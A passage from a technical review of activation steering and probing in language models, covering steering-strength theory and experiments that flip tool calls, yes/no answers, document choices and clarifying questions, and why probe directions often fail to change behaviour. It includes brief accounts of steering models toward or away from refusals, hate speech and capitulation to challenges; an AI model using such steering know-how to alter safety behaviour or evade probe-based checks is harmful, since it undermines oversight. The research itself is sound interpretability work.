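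Suppose an activation has two entries, the concept's score is their sum, and changing the first entry carries 100 times the penalty of an equal change to the second. The shortest step that raises the score by 1 adds 0.5 to each entry. Adding 0.01 to the first and 0.99 to the second raises the score by the same amount, with a step that is 40% longer but a penalty that is smaller by a factor of 25.

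The gains in real models were smaller. Wang and colleagues changed verb forms, such as "run" to "runs", and measured the KL divergence among unrelated tokens. In two models with 8 billion parameters, common steering methods caused 1.8 to 3.6 times as much divergence as their method did in the median case at early and middle layers. Their method uses the direction that is best in theory, but it beat mean-difference steering in only about 70% of cases. It also needs a few hundred partial runs of the model per case. And it accounts only for the next token, while an early decision may not show up in the text until hundreds of tokens later.

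### What happens as the strength grows

The quadratic formula describes only the start of the curve. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the rest for a simplified language model. In this model, each context has its own freely chosen activation, and a single matrix converts it into token scores. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

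For each token, M is the average log-probability after contexts that show the target concept minus the average log-probability after contexts that do not. In this model, steering along the mean-difference direction with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The table shows three tokens with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

| Strength α | Token with M = 0 | Token with M = 1 | Token with M = 2 |
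|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |

The middle token first gains probability and then loses it. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average, and that average increases with α. Every token provably follows this rise and fall except those with the highest and lowest M. The combined probability of the target concept's tokens keeps rising, along an S-shaped curve. A weak push may therefore have little visible effect, while a slightly stronger one may change the answer. Increasing α beyond that would mainly concentrate the probability on fewer tokens.

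They also prove that, for α near zero, the model's average error in predicting its training text grows as α² times half the variance of M. This is the Fisher penalty again, applied to a mean-difference vector. They assume that the unsteered model is already perfect on this text, and conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This doesn't rule out that steering can correct a particular wrong answer.

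Real transformers rescale the activation to a standard size before converting it into scores. If researchers add the vector at every token of the prompt and make α very large, the scores depend only on the vector and not on the prompt, so a flip at that strength is not evidence about the original decision. On a yes/no task where the model originally gave each answer equally often, getting stuck on one answer would flip half of its answers. This could be another reason, besides guessing, why flip rates levelled off near 50% when Cox and colleagues used random directions.

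Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including "evil" and "joy". They consistently found the predicted rise and fall in single tokens' probabilities and the quadratic growth in error. The S-shaped curve mostly held, but at some strengths punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the output broke down. They suggest finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps quality acceptable, though the best strength varies with the prompt.

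### How far a single token is from flipping

At the top of the stack, the minimal-step formula applies directly to the model's own choice. Suppose "yes" has the highest score and "no" is next. The difference between their scores is a linear function of the final activation, just like a probe's logit, and its weights are the difference between the two tokens' rows in W. The shortest push that makes "no" draw level therefore has length

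(score of "yes" − score of "no") / ‖row for "yes" − row for "no"‖

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, define a different safety margin, the Token Constraint Bound. They ask how far the final activation can move before the probabilities as a whole change by more than a tolerance ε. To a first approximation, the change in the probabilities is at most ‖J‖ times the length of the push, where J now describes how the probabilities respond to the final activation. The margin is therefore ε/‖J‖, with

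‖J‖² = Σ pᵢ² ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

Here wᵢ is the row of W for token i, and μ is the probability-weighted average of the rows. The margin is wide if the model puts nearly all probability on one token, because μ is then close to that token's row and the other terms have tiny weights. It is also wide if the probability is spread thinly over many tokens, because the squares of small probabilities are negligible.

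The margin does not reliably indicate how hard an answer is to flip. When two tokens each have 50% probability, a tiny push can swap them, yet the margin is well above zero. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B on 309 varied prompts, the margin had a correlation of 0.95 with how evenly the probability was spread and −0.40 with the top token's lead in score, so predictions with a larger lead tended to have a smaller margin. The margin increased with the lead only among 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, with a correlation of 0.62.

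A wide margin does not indicate a correct answer either. When Liu and colleagues added the clarification "7 days" to one school-level math problem, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, while the margin rose from 8 to 47.

### From the probe's reading to the model's behavior

A push after the last layer changes the next-token probabilities directly. A push at a middle layer may not change them, even if it moves a probe exactly to its target, because the formula for α includes only the probe's weights and the activation. It doesn't account for what later layers compute from that activation.

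Suppose two entries of the activation always rise and fall together in the probe's training data, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second predicts the outcome just as well. The shortest step that raises the probe's probability then changes only the second entry, so the probability can go from 5% to 90% while the output stays the same. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by deriving their direction from the later layers, but only for small steps and the next token.

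Gao and colleagues found a wide gap between the probe's output and the generated text. In a separate test, they used the minimal-step rule to steer responses to neutral movie-review prompts toward a target sentiment, and another language model rated how strongly each response expressed it, from 1 to 10. Across the 160 cases with valid outputs under every method, the average rating rose only from 1.7 to 2.9. In another example, they steered toward hate speech with the probe's target set at 0.9999, and the model wrote, "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

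## How much steering has it taken to flip answers in experiments?

Adding one vector at a single layer has flipped from a few percent to nearly all of a model's decisions, depending on the model, the task and the strength. The most effective strengths were large, often many times the average difference between the two outcomes. Most experiments added the vector at every token, although some newer results suggest that a few tokens can be enough.

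### Whether to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues measured flip rates at three strengths in each direction, adding their vector at every token in one layer. They used When2Call and a benchmark they adapted from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Each percentage below comes from 100 held-out requests.

| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Flipped into a tool call | Flipped out of a tool call |
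|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 16%, 38%, 62% | 10%, 26%, 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 11%, 32%, 53% | 6%, 12%, 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 3%, 13%, 21% | 10%, 9%, 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 29%, 52%, 79% | 9%, 27%, 58% |

For Qwen3-4B, every increase in strength raised the flip rate, and the rates had not levelled off at 12, so a stronger push might have flipped more decisions. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The upward trend is much larger than that, but small differences between cells mean little. (A separate breakdown in the paper counts 45 flips out of a tool call on When2Call at strength 12, not 49.)

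GLM-Z1-9B's flip rate was 21% on When2Call and 79% on BFCL, but much of that gap could come from the different steering strengths used. At the two closest strengths, 12 on When2Call and 10 on BFCL, the flip rates were 21% and 29% into a call and 11% and 9% out of one. The steering vectors also differed between the two benchmarks, which could explain some of the gap.

On When2Call, the rate at which GLM-Z1-9B dropped a tool call stayed near 10% at all three steering strengths. Although the rate didn't change with strength, these flips probably don't just reflect ordinary variation between runs, because that should also have caused some flips in the control with an unrelated true/false direction. A tenth of these requests may have been easy to flip, while the vector could not flip the rest.

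Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning mode switched off. At strength 12 on When2Call, the share flipped into a call fell from 62% to 29%, and the share flipped out of one fell from 49% to 18%. On BFCL, the rates fell from 53% to 27% and from 26% to 20%, respectively. This may be surprising, since reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that something is wrong.

A likely reason is that reasoning adds hundreds of tokens, and the researchers steered every one of them. Requests that flipped also tended to have longer reasoning. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's reasoning before steering averaged 420 tokens for requests that later flipped into a tool call and 158 for those that did not. The average was higher for flipped requests in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, although in one the gap was only 7 tokens out of about 700. But a model may also reason for longer when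 it is undecided, and its answer would then be easier to flip with any method. Steering the same number of tokens in every response would help separate the two explanations.

Another study of tool calls, *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), reports higher rates. In five models, stronger steering raised the share of requests with a tool call from near 0% to near 100%. For Qwen3-4B, the share reached 82%, and the model still mostly chose tools that suited the task. These overall rates don't show how each request changed, but a rise from near 0% to near 100% is possible only if steering can flip almost every decision.

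*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B along a trained probe's weights, adding needed tool calls that the models had not made and suppressing calls they did not need.

### Yes/no answers

Cox and colleagues steered models toward both "yes" and "no" at strengths from 0 to 20, in steps of 2. They steered at the layer where their probe was most accurate, and only on questions the model had answered correctly, so every flip produced a wrong answer. They plot flip rates for each of their five models and four tasks without tabulating them, and conclude that steering "often" flips answers. Steering flipped more answers than random vectors did in all 20 combinations of model and task, but had little effect on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B.

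They also print six randomly chosen flipped answers, with the steering strength used for each. Three came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B at strengths of 2, 2 and 6, one from Qwen 2.5 3B at 12, and two from Gemma 2 2B at 12 and 14. The examples show that an answer can flip near the bottom of the range, though these strengths are not the smallest that would have worked.

The top of the range is harder to interpret because strong steering often left the response without a readable answer, and the researchers excluded such responses from the flip rate. They also dropped any setting with fewer than 20 readable responses, and most of their tests ended before reaching 20. Suppose steering 100 responses flips 40 answers, leaves 10 unchanged and makes 50 unreadable. The flip rate is then 80%, although steering produced the opposite answer in only 40 of the 100 responses.

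### Which of two documents to follow

In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen3.5-0.8B questions, each with two documents that supported incompatible answers. In one example, document 1 dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and document 2 to 1985. The model often gave one of the answers without mentioning the disagreement.

They averaged activations over the tokens that state the answer, then took the difference between the means for answers from document 2 and answers from document 1. The resulting direction identified the chosen document on new questions with an AUROC of 0.994. Readings at the end of the prompt were much weaker, so this choice becomes readable later than the tool-call decisions, roughly when the model starts to state its answer.

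The researchers tried to change the model's choice by adding the direction at layer 13 of 24, over the last 32 tokens of the prompt and about seven tokens around the start of the answer. They tested 100 questions with the documents in both orders, for 200 cases.

| Steering | Answers from document 2 | Switched to document 2 | Switched to document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | – | – |
| Strength +3 | 74.7% | 41 | 1 |
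| Strength −3 | 32.2% | 1 | 35 |
| Random direction | 51.0–52.3% | – | – |

Without steering, 97 answers came from document 1 and 103 from document 2, so the flip rates were about 42% toward document 2 and 34% toward document 1. The steered percentages in the table leave out responses that matched neither document or both. Nearly all of the flips went the intended way, and an equally strong push in a random direction changed almost nothing, which is good evidence that the steering direction affects the choice. But the steered tokens include the start of the answer, so the push may have acted partly on the wording there. The method of Cox and colleagues raises the same concern.

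Steering had a much weaker effect when the experiment was repeated on Gemma 3 1B. It changed the chosen document in 28 of 960 runs, 27 of them as intended, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. The steering strength was only 0.05, which is 60 times weaker than for Qwen if the scaling was the same. The result therefore shows that a very small push has a detectable effect, but not that Gemma's choices are harder to change than Qwen's.

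### Whether to ask a clarifying question

The models so far are small, but Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, steered Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. The requests had a mildly objectionable premise, such as drafting an unkind message, and the model responded to 42 of 100 with a clarifying question. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted whether it would do so with 87% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of that accuracy came from the wording of the requests, because a probe using only the activations of a separate model with 1 billion parameters reached 72%.

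Jalal-Kamali computed a mean-difference vector from half of the requests, scaled it to a length of 1, and tested it on the other 50. The vector was added at every token at layer 40 of 80, and the model generated text without randomness.

| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that ask a clarifying question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

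Steering at −12 eliminated all 20 clarifying questions. Steering at +12 turned 23 of the other 30 responses (77%) into clarifying questions, and no clarifying questions were lost. Both rates are among the highest in any of these experiments, and the text remained fluent. Weak steering was better at removing clarifying questions than at adding them. At −3, their number fell by 12 out of 20, while at +3 it rose by only 5 out of a possible 30.

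These additions had no random-direction control, but a second experiment did. Jalal-Kamali removed the part of the activation that lies along the unit vector v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Removing the vector's direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 in one half of the requests and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 questions, respectively. The removal had to cover every layer because later layers can restore what was removed earlier, whereas adding the vector at one layer was enough to change the behavior.

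### Putting the strengths on a common scale

A strength of 12 means different things in these experiments. Esakkiraja and colleagues and Cox and colleagues multiplied the raw mean-difference vector v by the strength α. If each activation's score is its dot product with v, the average scores of the two classes differ by ‖v‖², and adding αv raises a score by α‖v‖². A strength of 0.5 therefore moves the score of an average request without a tool call to the midpoint between the two class averages, and a strength of 1 moves it to the average for tool-call requests.

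Requests that start farther from the midpoint need only a slightly stronger push. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread and separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.95. The two class averages are then about 2.3 standard deviations apart, and a strength of 2 moves all but about 1 in 4,000 requests past the midpoint.

Yet at a steering strength of 4, Qwen3-4B still called no tool on 84 of the 100 When2Call requests where it had not called one before. At a strength of 12, it still called none on 38. The steering was almost certainly large enough to move these activations past the midpoint, but the rest of the computation did not turn that shift into a tool call.

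*Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* describes a related test that fixed the activation's component along the tool-call direction at a chosen value instead of adding to it. This also changed tool-call decisions, but over a narrower range than adding a vector did. Strong steering may therefore do more than replace one ordinary internal state with the other.

The other two experiments used vectors of length 1, so their strengths cannot be converted into class gaps without knowing how large the gaps were. We can instead compare the length of the push with the length of the activation, as in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026):

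ρ = ‖h' − h‖ / ‖h‖

For a vector of length 1, this is |α|/‖h‖. The median length of Llama's activations at layer 40 was 12.1, so strengths of 3, 6 and 12 come to about 25%, 50% and 99%. Assefa and Cho multiplied their vector by a strength δ and by the root mean square of the activation's entries. For an activation with d entries, the root mean square is ‖h‖/√d, which gives

ρ = |δ|/√d

If d is 1,024, then √d is 32, and a strength of 3 adds a vector about 9% as long as the activation. For the raw mean-difference vector v, ρ is |α|‖v‖/‖h‖, so if v were 5% as long as the activation, ρ would be 60% at a strength of 12.

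| Experiment | Highest strength | In class gaps | Relative to the activation's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (Esakkiraja and colleagues) | 12 or 30 | 12 or 30 | not reported |
| Yes/no answers (Cox and colleagues) | 20 | 20 | not reported |
| Choice of document (Assefa and Cho) | 3 | not reported | 9%, if d = 1,024 |
| Clarifying questions (Jalal-Kamali) | 12 | not reported | 99% |

No experiment reports both measures, and the models and tasks differ too much to place the results on one curve. Still, the comparison shows that the strength of 3 in the document experiment was fairly small, yet it flipped more than a third of the answers. At a strength of 12 in Llama, the added vector was about as long as the activation itself.

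Stronger steering does not always change the decisions that resisted weaker steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the scores of the competing answers, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic. *Steering the Language Axis*, on switching a model's output from English to Chinese, also links large values of ρ to unstable text, and many of the settings that worked used modest values. Llama's fluent responses at 99% show that the strength at which text breaks down varies a great deal between models, layers and directions.

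### How few tokens are enough?

If a model has decided by the end of the prompt, changing its state once at that point should be enough to flip its answer. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Token Can Be Enough* by steering either the last prompt token alone or that token and the next four. They used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five tasks, including refusing harmful requests and writing politely.

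Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, and it did less damage to the model's accuracy on other questions. In some settings, steering throughout the response had a stronger effect. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a prompt asking how to synthesize a dangerous opioid, and the model began its response with "Sorry" and refused.

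The effect can outlast a long stretch of reasoning. Two of the tasks used steering to control whether the model put its final answer to a math problem in a box or in plain text, and early steering still influenced this after the model had finished reasoning. However, these tasks did not test whether steering could reverse the model's solutions. It is also unclear how the effect persists. The steered activation may continue to influence later tokens directly, or it may change the first few words, which then shape the rest. For example, once a response starts with "Sorry", a refusal is likely even without further steering.

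Steering one token may require a stronger push. When a later token attends to earlier ones, it takes a weighted average of information from them. Adding λr at several tokens shifts this average in proportion to λ times the sum of their attention weights. To produce the same shift from a single token j, the strength has to be

β = λ · (sum of the weights of all steered tokens) / (weight of token j)

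If the model attends equally to 128 tokens, steering only token j takes a strength of 12.8 to match steering all of them at 0.1. If token j gets ten times as much attention as each of the others, a strength of 1.4 is enough. The formula assumes that steering leaves the attention weights unchanged, which is only roughly true. But on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength matched the attention output better than any other strength Zhu and Zhu tried. They caution that the best strength for changing behavior may be different, because repeated steering also alters everything the model computes afterwards.

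The choice of token also matters. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes steering Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct while it wrote multiple-choice questions, to change which option would be correct. Steering the second-to-last token of the question worked better and more consistently than steering the last. The last token is usually a question mark, and its activation may vary too little between questions to provide a useful direction.

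In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), a single steering push also changed which tool a model called. On the ToolBench benchmark, it switched calls between tools from different domains, but never between tools in the same domain. On another benchmark, MetaTool, it switched most calls, though fewer when the tools were more alike. The push still worked at middle layers after the researchers removed the part of the vector that directly favors the new tool's name, so it did more than make that name more likely.

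The strongest single-position results come from patching, in which researchers replace part of an activation with the corresponding part from another run. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) tests this in transformers that pass each token through the same layers several times. The models had to follow a chain of facts from a starting entity to an answer. Partway through the chain, the researchers patched one position with values from a run that started from a different entity but had the same steps left. The final answer matched the other run's answer in 79% to 97% of cases. When the other run had reached the same entity as the original run, patching mostly left the answer unchanged.

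These rates are higher than most steering results, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers chose cases where a probe could confidently read every entity up to the patched position, and they took the replacement from a run that was already heading for the desired answer. A mean-difference vector is averaged over many requests, so it lacks the detail specific to a single run.

The best position for steering may also come after the prompt. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) compares runs in which retrieved documents supported a model's instructions with runs in which they conflicted. Patching one activation early in the answer restored the model's preference for valid answers much better than patching the entire span of the documents or of the instructions. This fits Assefa and Cho's finding that the choice between two documents is most readable around the answer,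 and it suggests that steering at the end of the prompt would be too early for some decisions.

### Changing only the uncertain tokens

Another way to limit an intervention is to wait until the model is unsure what to write next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is 0.7 when two tokens are equally likely and 2 when about seven are. Whenever it exceeded a threshold, they computed the next-token probabilities a second time with the phrase "OUTPUT ERROR" added to the text, and moved the original probabilities away from the result:

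log P(new) = 1.5 log P(original) − 0.5 log P(with "OUTPUT ERROR")

The probabilities then need rescaling to sum to 1. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and the phrase makes the first one 1.5 times as likely as the second. The formula lowers the first token to 45% and raises the second to 55%, so the model's preferred token changes. If the first token had started at 99% and the phrase had shifted the odds by the same factor, the formula would have lowered it only to 98.8%, so a change large enough to flip an uncertain choice has almost no effect on a confident one.

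The table gives the average scores of DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained on R1's output, across six benchmarks.

| Tokens changed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| All | 65.2% |
| Entropy above 0.5 (21.8% of tokens) | 71.0% |
| Entropy above 2 (3.6% of tokens) | 66.6% |

Changing 3.6% of the tokens helped slightly more than changing all of them. On GPQA-Diamond's science questions, the score rose from 29% to 52% with the lower threshold, so at least 22% of the answers changed. Part of that gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself rather than from changing its decision. The gains were smaller in larger models. Qwen3-32B's average score rose by only 1 percentage point at its best setting.

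In a separate test on competition math, Yang and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-8B's output probabilities, rather than its activations, at either uncertain or confident tokens. The model scored 73.8% with no adjustment, 78.3% when they adjusted only tokens with an entropy above 1.5, and 71.7% when they adjusted only the others. These results suggest where to intervene on a decision, but the method is designed to improve answers. It doesn't detect the model's answer in advance or provide a way to push the model toward a chosen one.

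*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) locates the important tokens by comparing two models. As a weaker model wrote, the researchers replaced its token wherever a stronger reasoning model's predictions differed sharply. Replacing about 4% of the tokens this way improved the results more than replacing a random 25% or the first 25% of the response. The share of tokens replaced varied by model. In a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replacing about 20% closed 91% of the gap in how often the models solved a problem at least once in eight attempts.

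Replacing only the beginning worked poorly, while steering a single token at the end of the prompt succeeded, perhaps because the tasks differed. A refusal is often settled in the first words of a response, whereas a long solution can go wrong at many points. Brief early steering is therefore most promising for decisions the model makes early and keeps, such as which tool to use, and less promising for answers it works out step by step.

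## Why can a direction that predicts the answer fail to change it?

A probe finds a direction along which activations differ between two outcomes. Steering along it changes the answer only if the later layers respond to that direction, and several experiments suggest that they often barely do. Other failures may have simpler causes, such as steering too weakly, choosing a poor layer, or using a direction that never predicted anything.

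### Failed attempts

The clearest failure is GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested alongside five instruction-tuned models. On the anachronisms task, their probe predicted the model's answers with an AUROC above 0.9 before the reasoning began. Yet steering along the same direction flipped hardly more answers than steering with random vectors. Both flip rates were low on all four tasks, so neither kind of steering simply broke the model.

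Steering can have an effect too small to flip the answer, so Zhang and colleagues measured the change in δ, the log-odds of "yes" against "no". They shifted the activation at the latest token along a direction fitted to predict δ, then recomputed δ. The table gives their results for layer 24, where steering had the clearest effect.

| Strength | Average shift in δ | Moved in the intended direction | Favored answer changed |
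|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.022 | 63% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.058 | 68% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.115 | 68% | 1.6% |

Before steering, δ was 2.58 away from zero on average, so the strongest push covered less than 5% of that distance. In a small test where the model finished its response, steering changed no final answers.

For a small push, the effect on δ is approximately

δ(h + αv) ≈ δ(h) + α(s·v)

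where s is the gradient of δ, a list of how strongly δ responds to each entry of the activation. A probe's weights w determine how far its own reading moves, but s determines how far the answer moves, and nothing in the probe's training forces w and s to align. At a strength of 8, Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that s·v was only about 0.014. If the effect stayed proportional, flipping a typical answer would take a strength of about 180. They stopped at 8 and pushed one token at a time, whereas most of the successful experiments pushed every token. Their result shows that the direction had a weak effect, but not that a stronger push would have failed.

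Some directions only appear to predict the answer. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with a scripted remark such as "Are you sure?" When the first answer was right, the models switched to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time. The researchers tested whether the activation just before the second answer predicts if the model will give in.

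They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if it reached an AUROC of 0.70 and beat a test with shuffled labels. They reserved half of the questions for later steering experiments. From the other half, they selected questions on which the model had given in to at least one challenge and resisted at least one. For each of these questions, they took the difference in mean activations between the challenges the model gave in to and those it resisted, then averaged the differences across questions. Comparing activations within the same question stops the direction from merely picking out difficult topics.

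Next, they scored each question using a direction computed only from other questions, because responses to the same question share most of their text. To estimate the scores expected by chance, they shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the procedure. They set the threshold at the average of these scores plus two standard deviations. Finally, they applied the same method to a difference known to exist, whether or not the prompt contained a challenge.

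| AUROC | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the questions used to compute the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| On held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| For the presence of a challenge | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neither model came close to an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out questions. Skipping these checks would have been most misleading in a pilot with 52 responses from Qwen, where the direction's AUROC was 0.81 on the data used to compute it but 0.53 on held-out questions. Each activation had 1,536 entries, about 30 for every response, and with that many entries a difference in means can separate almost any labeling of the examples used to compute it.

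Aamir and Bin Adil planned to test whether the direction affected behavior only if it passed their prediction test. It did not pass, so they ran no steering experiments. Their null result concerns linear prediction at one token in two very small models. It suggests that some steering attempts elsewhere may have failed because the direction reflected chance patterns in a small dataset, and so should not have been expected to change anything.

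*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examined the same question in eight models and removed the direction in three of them. Removing directions with AUROCs of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, although the weaker direction was statistically significant. Removing one with an AUROC of 0.778 lowered the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points.

This pattern does not give a general AUROC threshold above which steering works. Cox and colleagues' steering beat random vectors even on logic puzzles where the AUROC was about 0.69, but failed on GPT-OSS-20B with an AUROC above 0.9. The interventions also differ in how far they can move the activation. Removing a direction takes away only the activation's existing component along it, while adding a long vector can push the activation far outside its usual range.

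A better method of finding the direction might help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods, using a transformer with only 3 million parameters. The transformer was trained on ChainSearch, a puzzle in which the model combines some of six numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by computing 10 × 50 − 75. The model writes out its search, including the moves it undoes, and solves 71% of the puzzles. Probes predicted success better than chance early in the search, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end.

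The researchers steered with a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and failed searches, and a vector they optimized directly. For the last, they froze the model and adjusted the vector to make a correct final expression more likely, given the search the model had already written. Only this method accounts for how the later layers respond. The table shows results on 256 puzzles from steering attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention.

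| Steering direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Mean difference | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimized | 5 | 3 |

These differences are all small enough to be due to chance. Changing the layer, token position or steering strength did not consistently help, and neither did reversing the mean-difference vector. More frequent steering changed more answers but mostly spoiled them. The methods also produced different directions. In the residual stream, the optimized vectors were about as unrelated to the vectors from the other two methods as random vectors would be.

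The optimized vector may have failed because the researchers fitted it to completed searches but tested it while the model wrote new ones. A more basic obstacle is that the model has to find a particular expression to solve the puzzle, and a direction that indicates a promising search can't supply the missing steps. A yes-or-no decision doesn't have this obstacle because the only alternative to "no" is "yes". The experiment is therefore better evidence about steering toward correct answers than about flipping a two-way decision.

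### Readable but unused

The most direct explanation for these failures is that the later layers make little use of the direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compares two directions in the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for willingness to take risks. The probes accounted for almost the same share of the variation in each trait (79.2% and 79.5%), and the vectors had similar lengths. The tool vector changed the model's behavior as intended, but the risk vector could only suppress behavior, not redirect it.

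A model can also use only part of a direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction at one layer flipped the model's behavior on 18.1% of statements. To locate the effect, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped 6.8%. Removing 16 that aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the output flipped 12.1%, while removing 16 random features flipped 0.7%. Much of the direction's effect came from a small part of it, and the probe's weights were a poor way to identify that part.

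Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in attention heads. The output of the best single head predicted δ with a correlation of up to 0.97, but steering the most predictive heads shifted δ by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.070 for randomly chosen heads. The median shifts were about equal, so the random heads may not be better, but the predictive heads had no advantage.

Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which layer to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that probes on Gemma-2-2B exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer for five families of concepts, yet steering at the probe's best layer had almost no effect. Each activation has 2,304 entries, so a probe can find some way to separate two groups at almost any layer. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026), which covers three multimodal models, the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100% of the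 way up the stack, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%.

Cox and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B at the layer where their probe had the highest AUROC. Another layer might have worked better, which weakens their null result for this model.

Steering at a single layer may also fail to change the answer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), a push at one layer changed the readings of probes just above it, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. When the push was applied across a range of layers, the change lasted to the output. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore steers five neighboring layers at once and selects them by their measured effect on the output instead of by probe accuracy.

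If unused directions are the problem, excluding them from the probe should improve steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a test that restricted the probe's weights to the directions to which later computation responds most strongly. Median probe accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, particularly at early and middle layers. This is better evidence than a failed steering attempt because it shows that the same kind of probe steers better once unused directions are excluded.

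### Detecting a behavior or predicting it

Kortukov and colleagues propose that many steering vectors represent detection features, which respond to a behavior already present in the text, when they should represent prediction features, which indicate how likely the behavior is later on. This happens because researchers often build steering vectors from finished responses.

The evidence is that probes trained only on final answers predicted poorly from early reasoning. They did worse than probes trained on every sentence, but the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and nearly disappeared on the final answers.

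They conclude that prediction features are the more natural target to intervene on. They didn't test this with steering vectors. They steered only with a vector built from final answers, and compared it with a method that selects among candidate sentences. Other results fit the proposal poorly. Cox and colleagues built their vector from activations before the reasoning, so it could not have been detecting an answer in the text, and it still failed on GPT-OSS-20B. Assefa and Cho built theirs from the tokens of finished answers, and it flipped more than a third of their model's choices between documents. The distinction between predicting and detecting an answer explains why some probes work badly on early reasoning, but we can't reliably use it to predict which vectors will steer the model.

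Kortukov and colleagues' own vector also had mixed results on GPT-OSS-20B. On three of six datasets it changed the model's behavior more than sentence selection did. On the other three, which tested refusals, hidden instructions and wealth seeking, it broke almost every response. (The paper's introduction counts only two such datasets.)

The push may have been too strong. They scaled the vector to the length of the average activation and, in the sweep they describe, tried multiples of 0.5. Even the weakest push was therefore about half as long as the activation, far above the roughly 9% that may have been enough for Assefa and Cho. A weaker push might have changed the behavior without destroying the text.

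### Directions that depend on the prompt format

A direction found with one prompt format may not be the relevant one in another. Zhang and colleagues trained a readout of δ on two of their three parity formats and tested it on the third. When they tested on the reworded template, the readout's correlation with δ was only 0.38 to 0.44, depending on which layers it used, while a readout trained on that template reached about 0.95. Testing on the other two formats gave correlations of 0.70 to 0.77.

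The three formats apparently share the information but represent it along different directions. A single readout trained on all three worked well on each, so the information was present in every format. A simple correction for differences in the activations' average and scale did not close the gap, so those differences alone do not explain it.

If the relevant direction turns by 80 degrees between formats, only 17% of a push along the old direction acts along the new one, so the push would have to be nearly six times as long to have the same effect. That would be enough to make steering fail in practice. But Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a vector from one format can steer another, and a different experiment suggests that it can.

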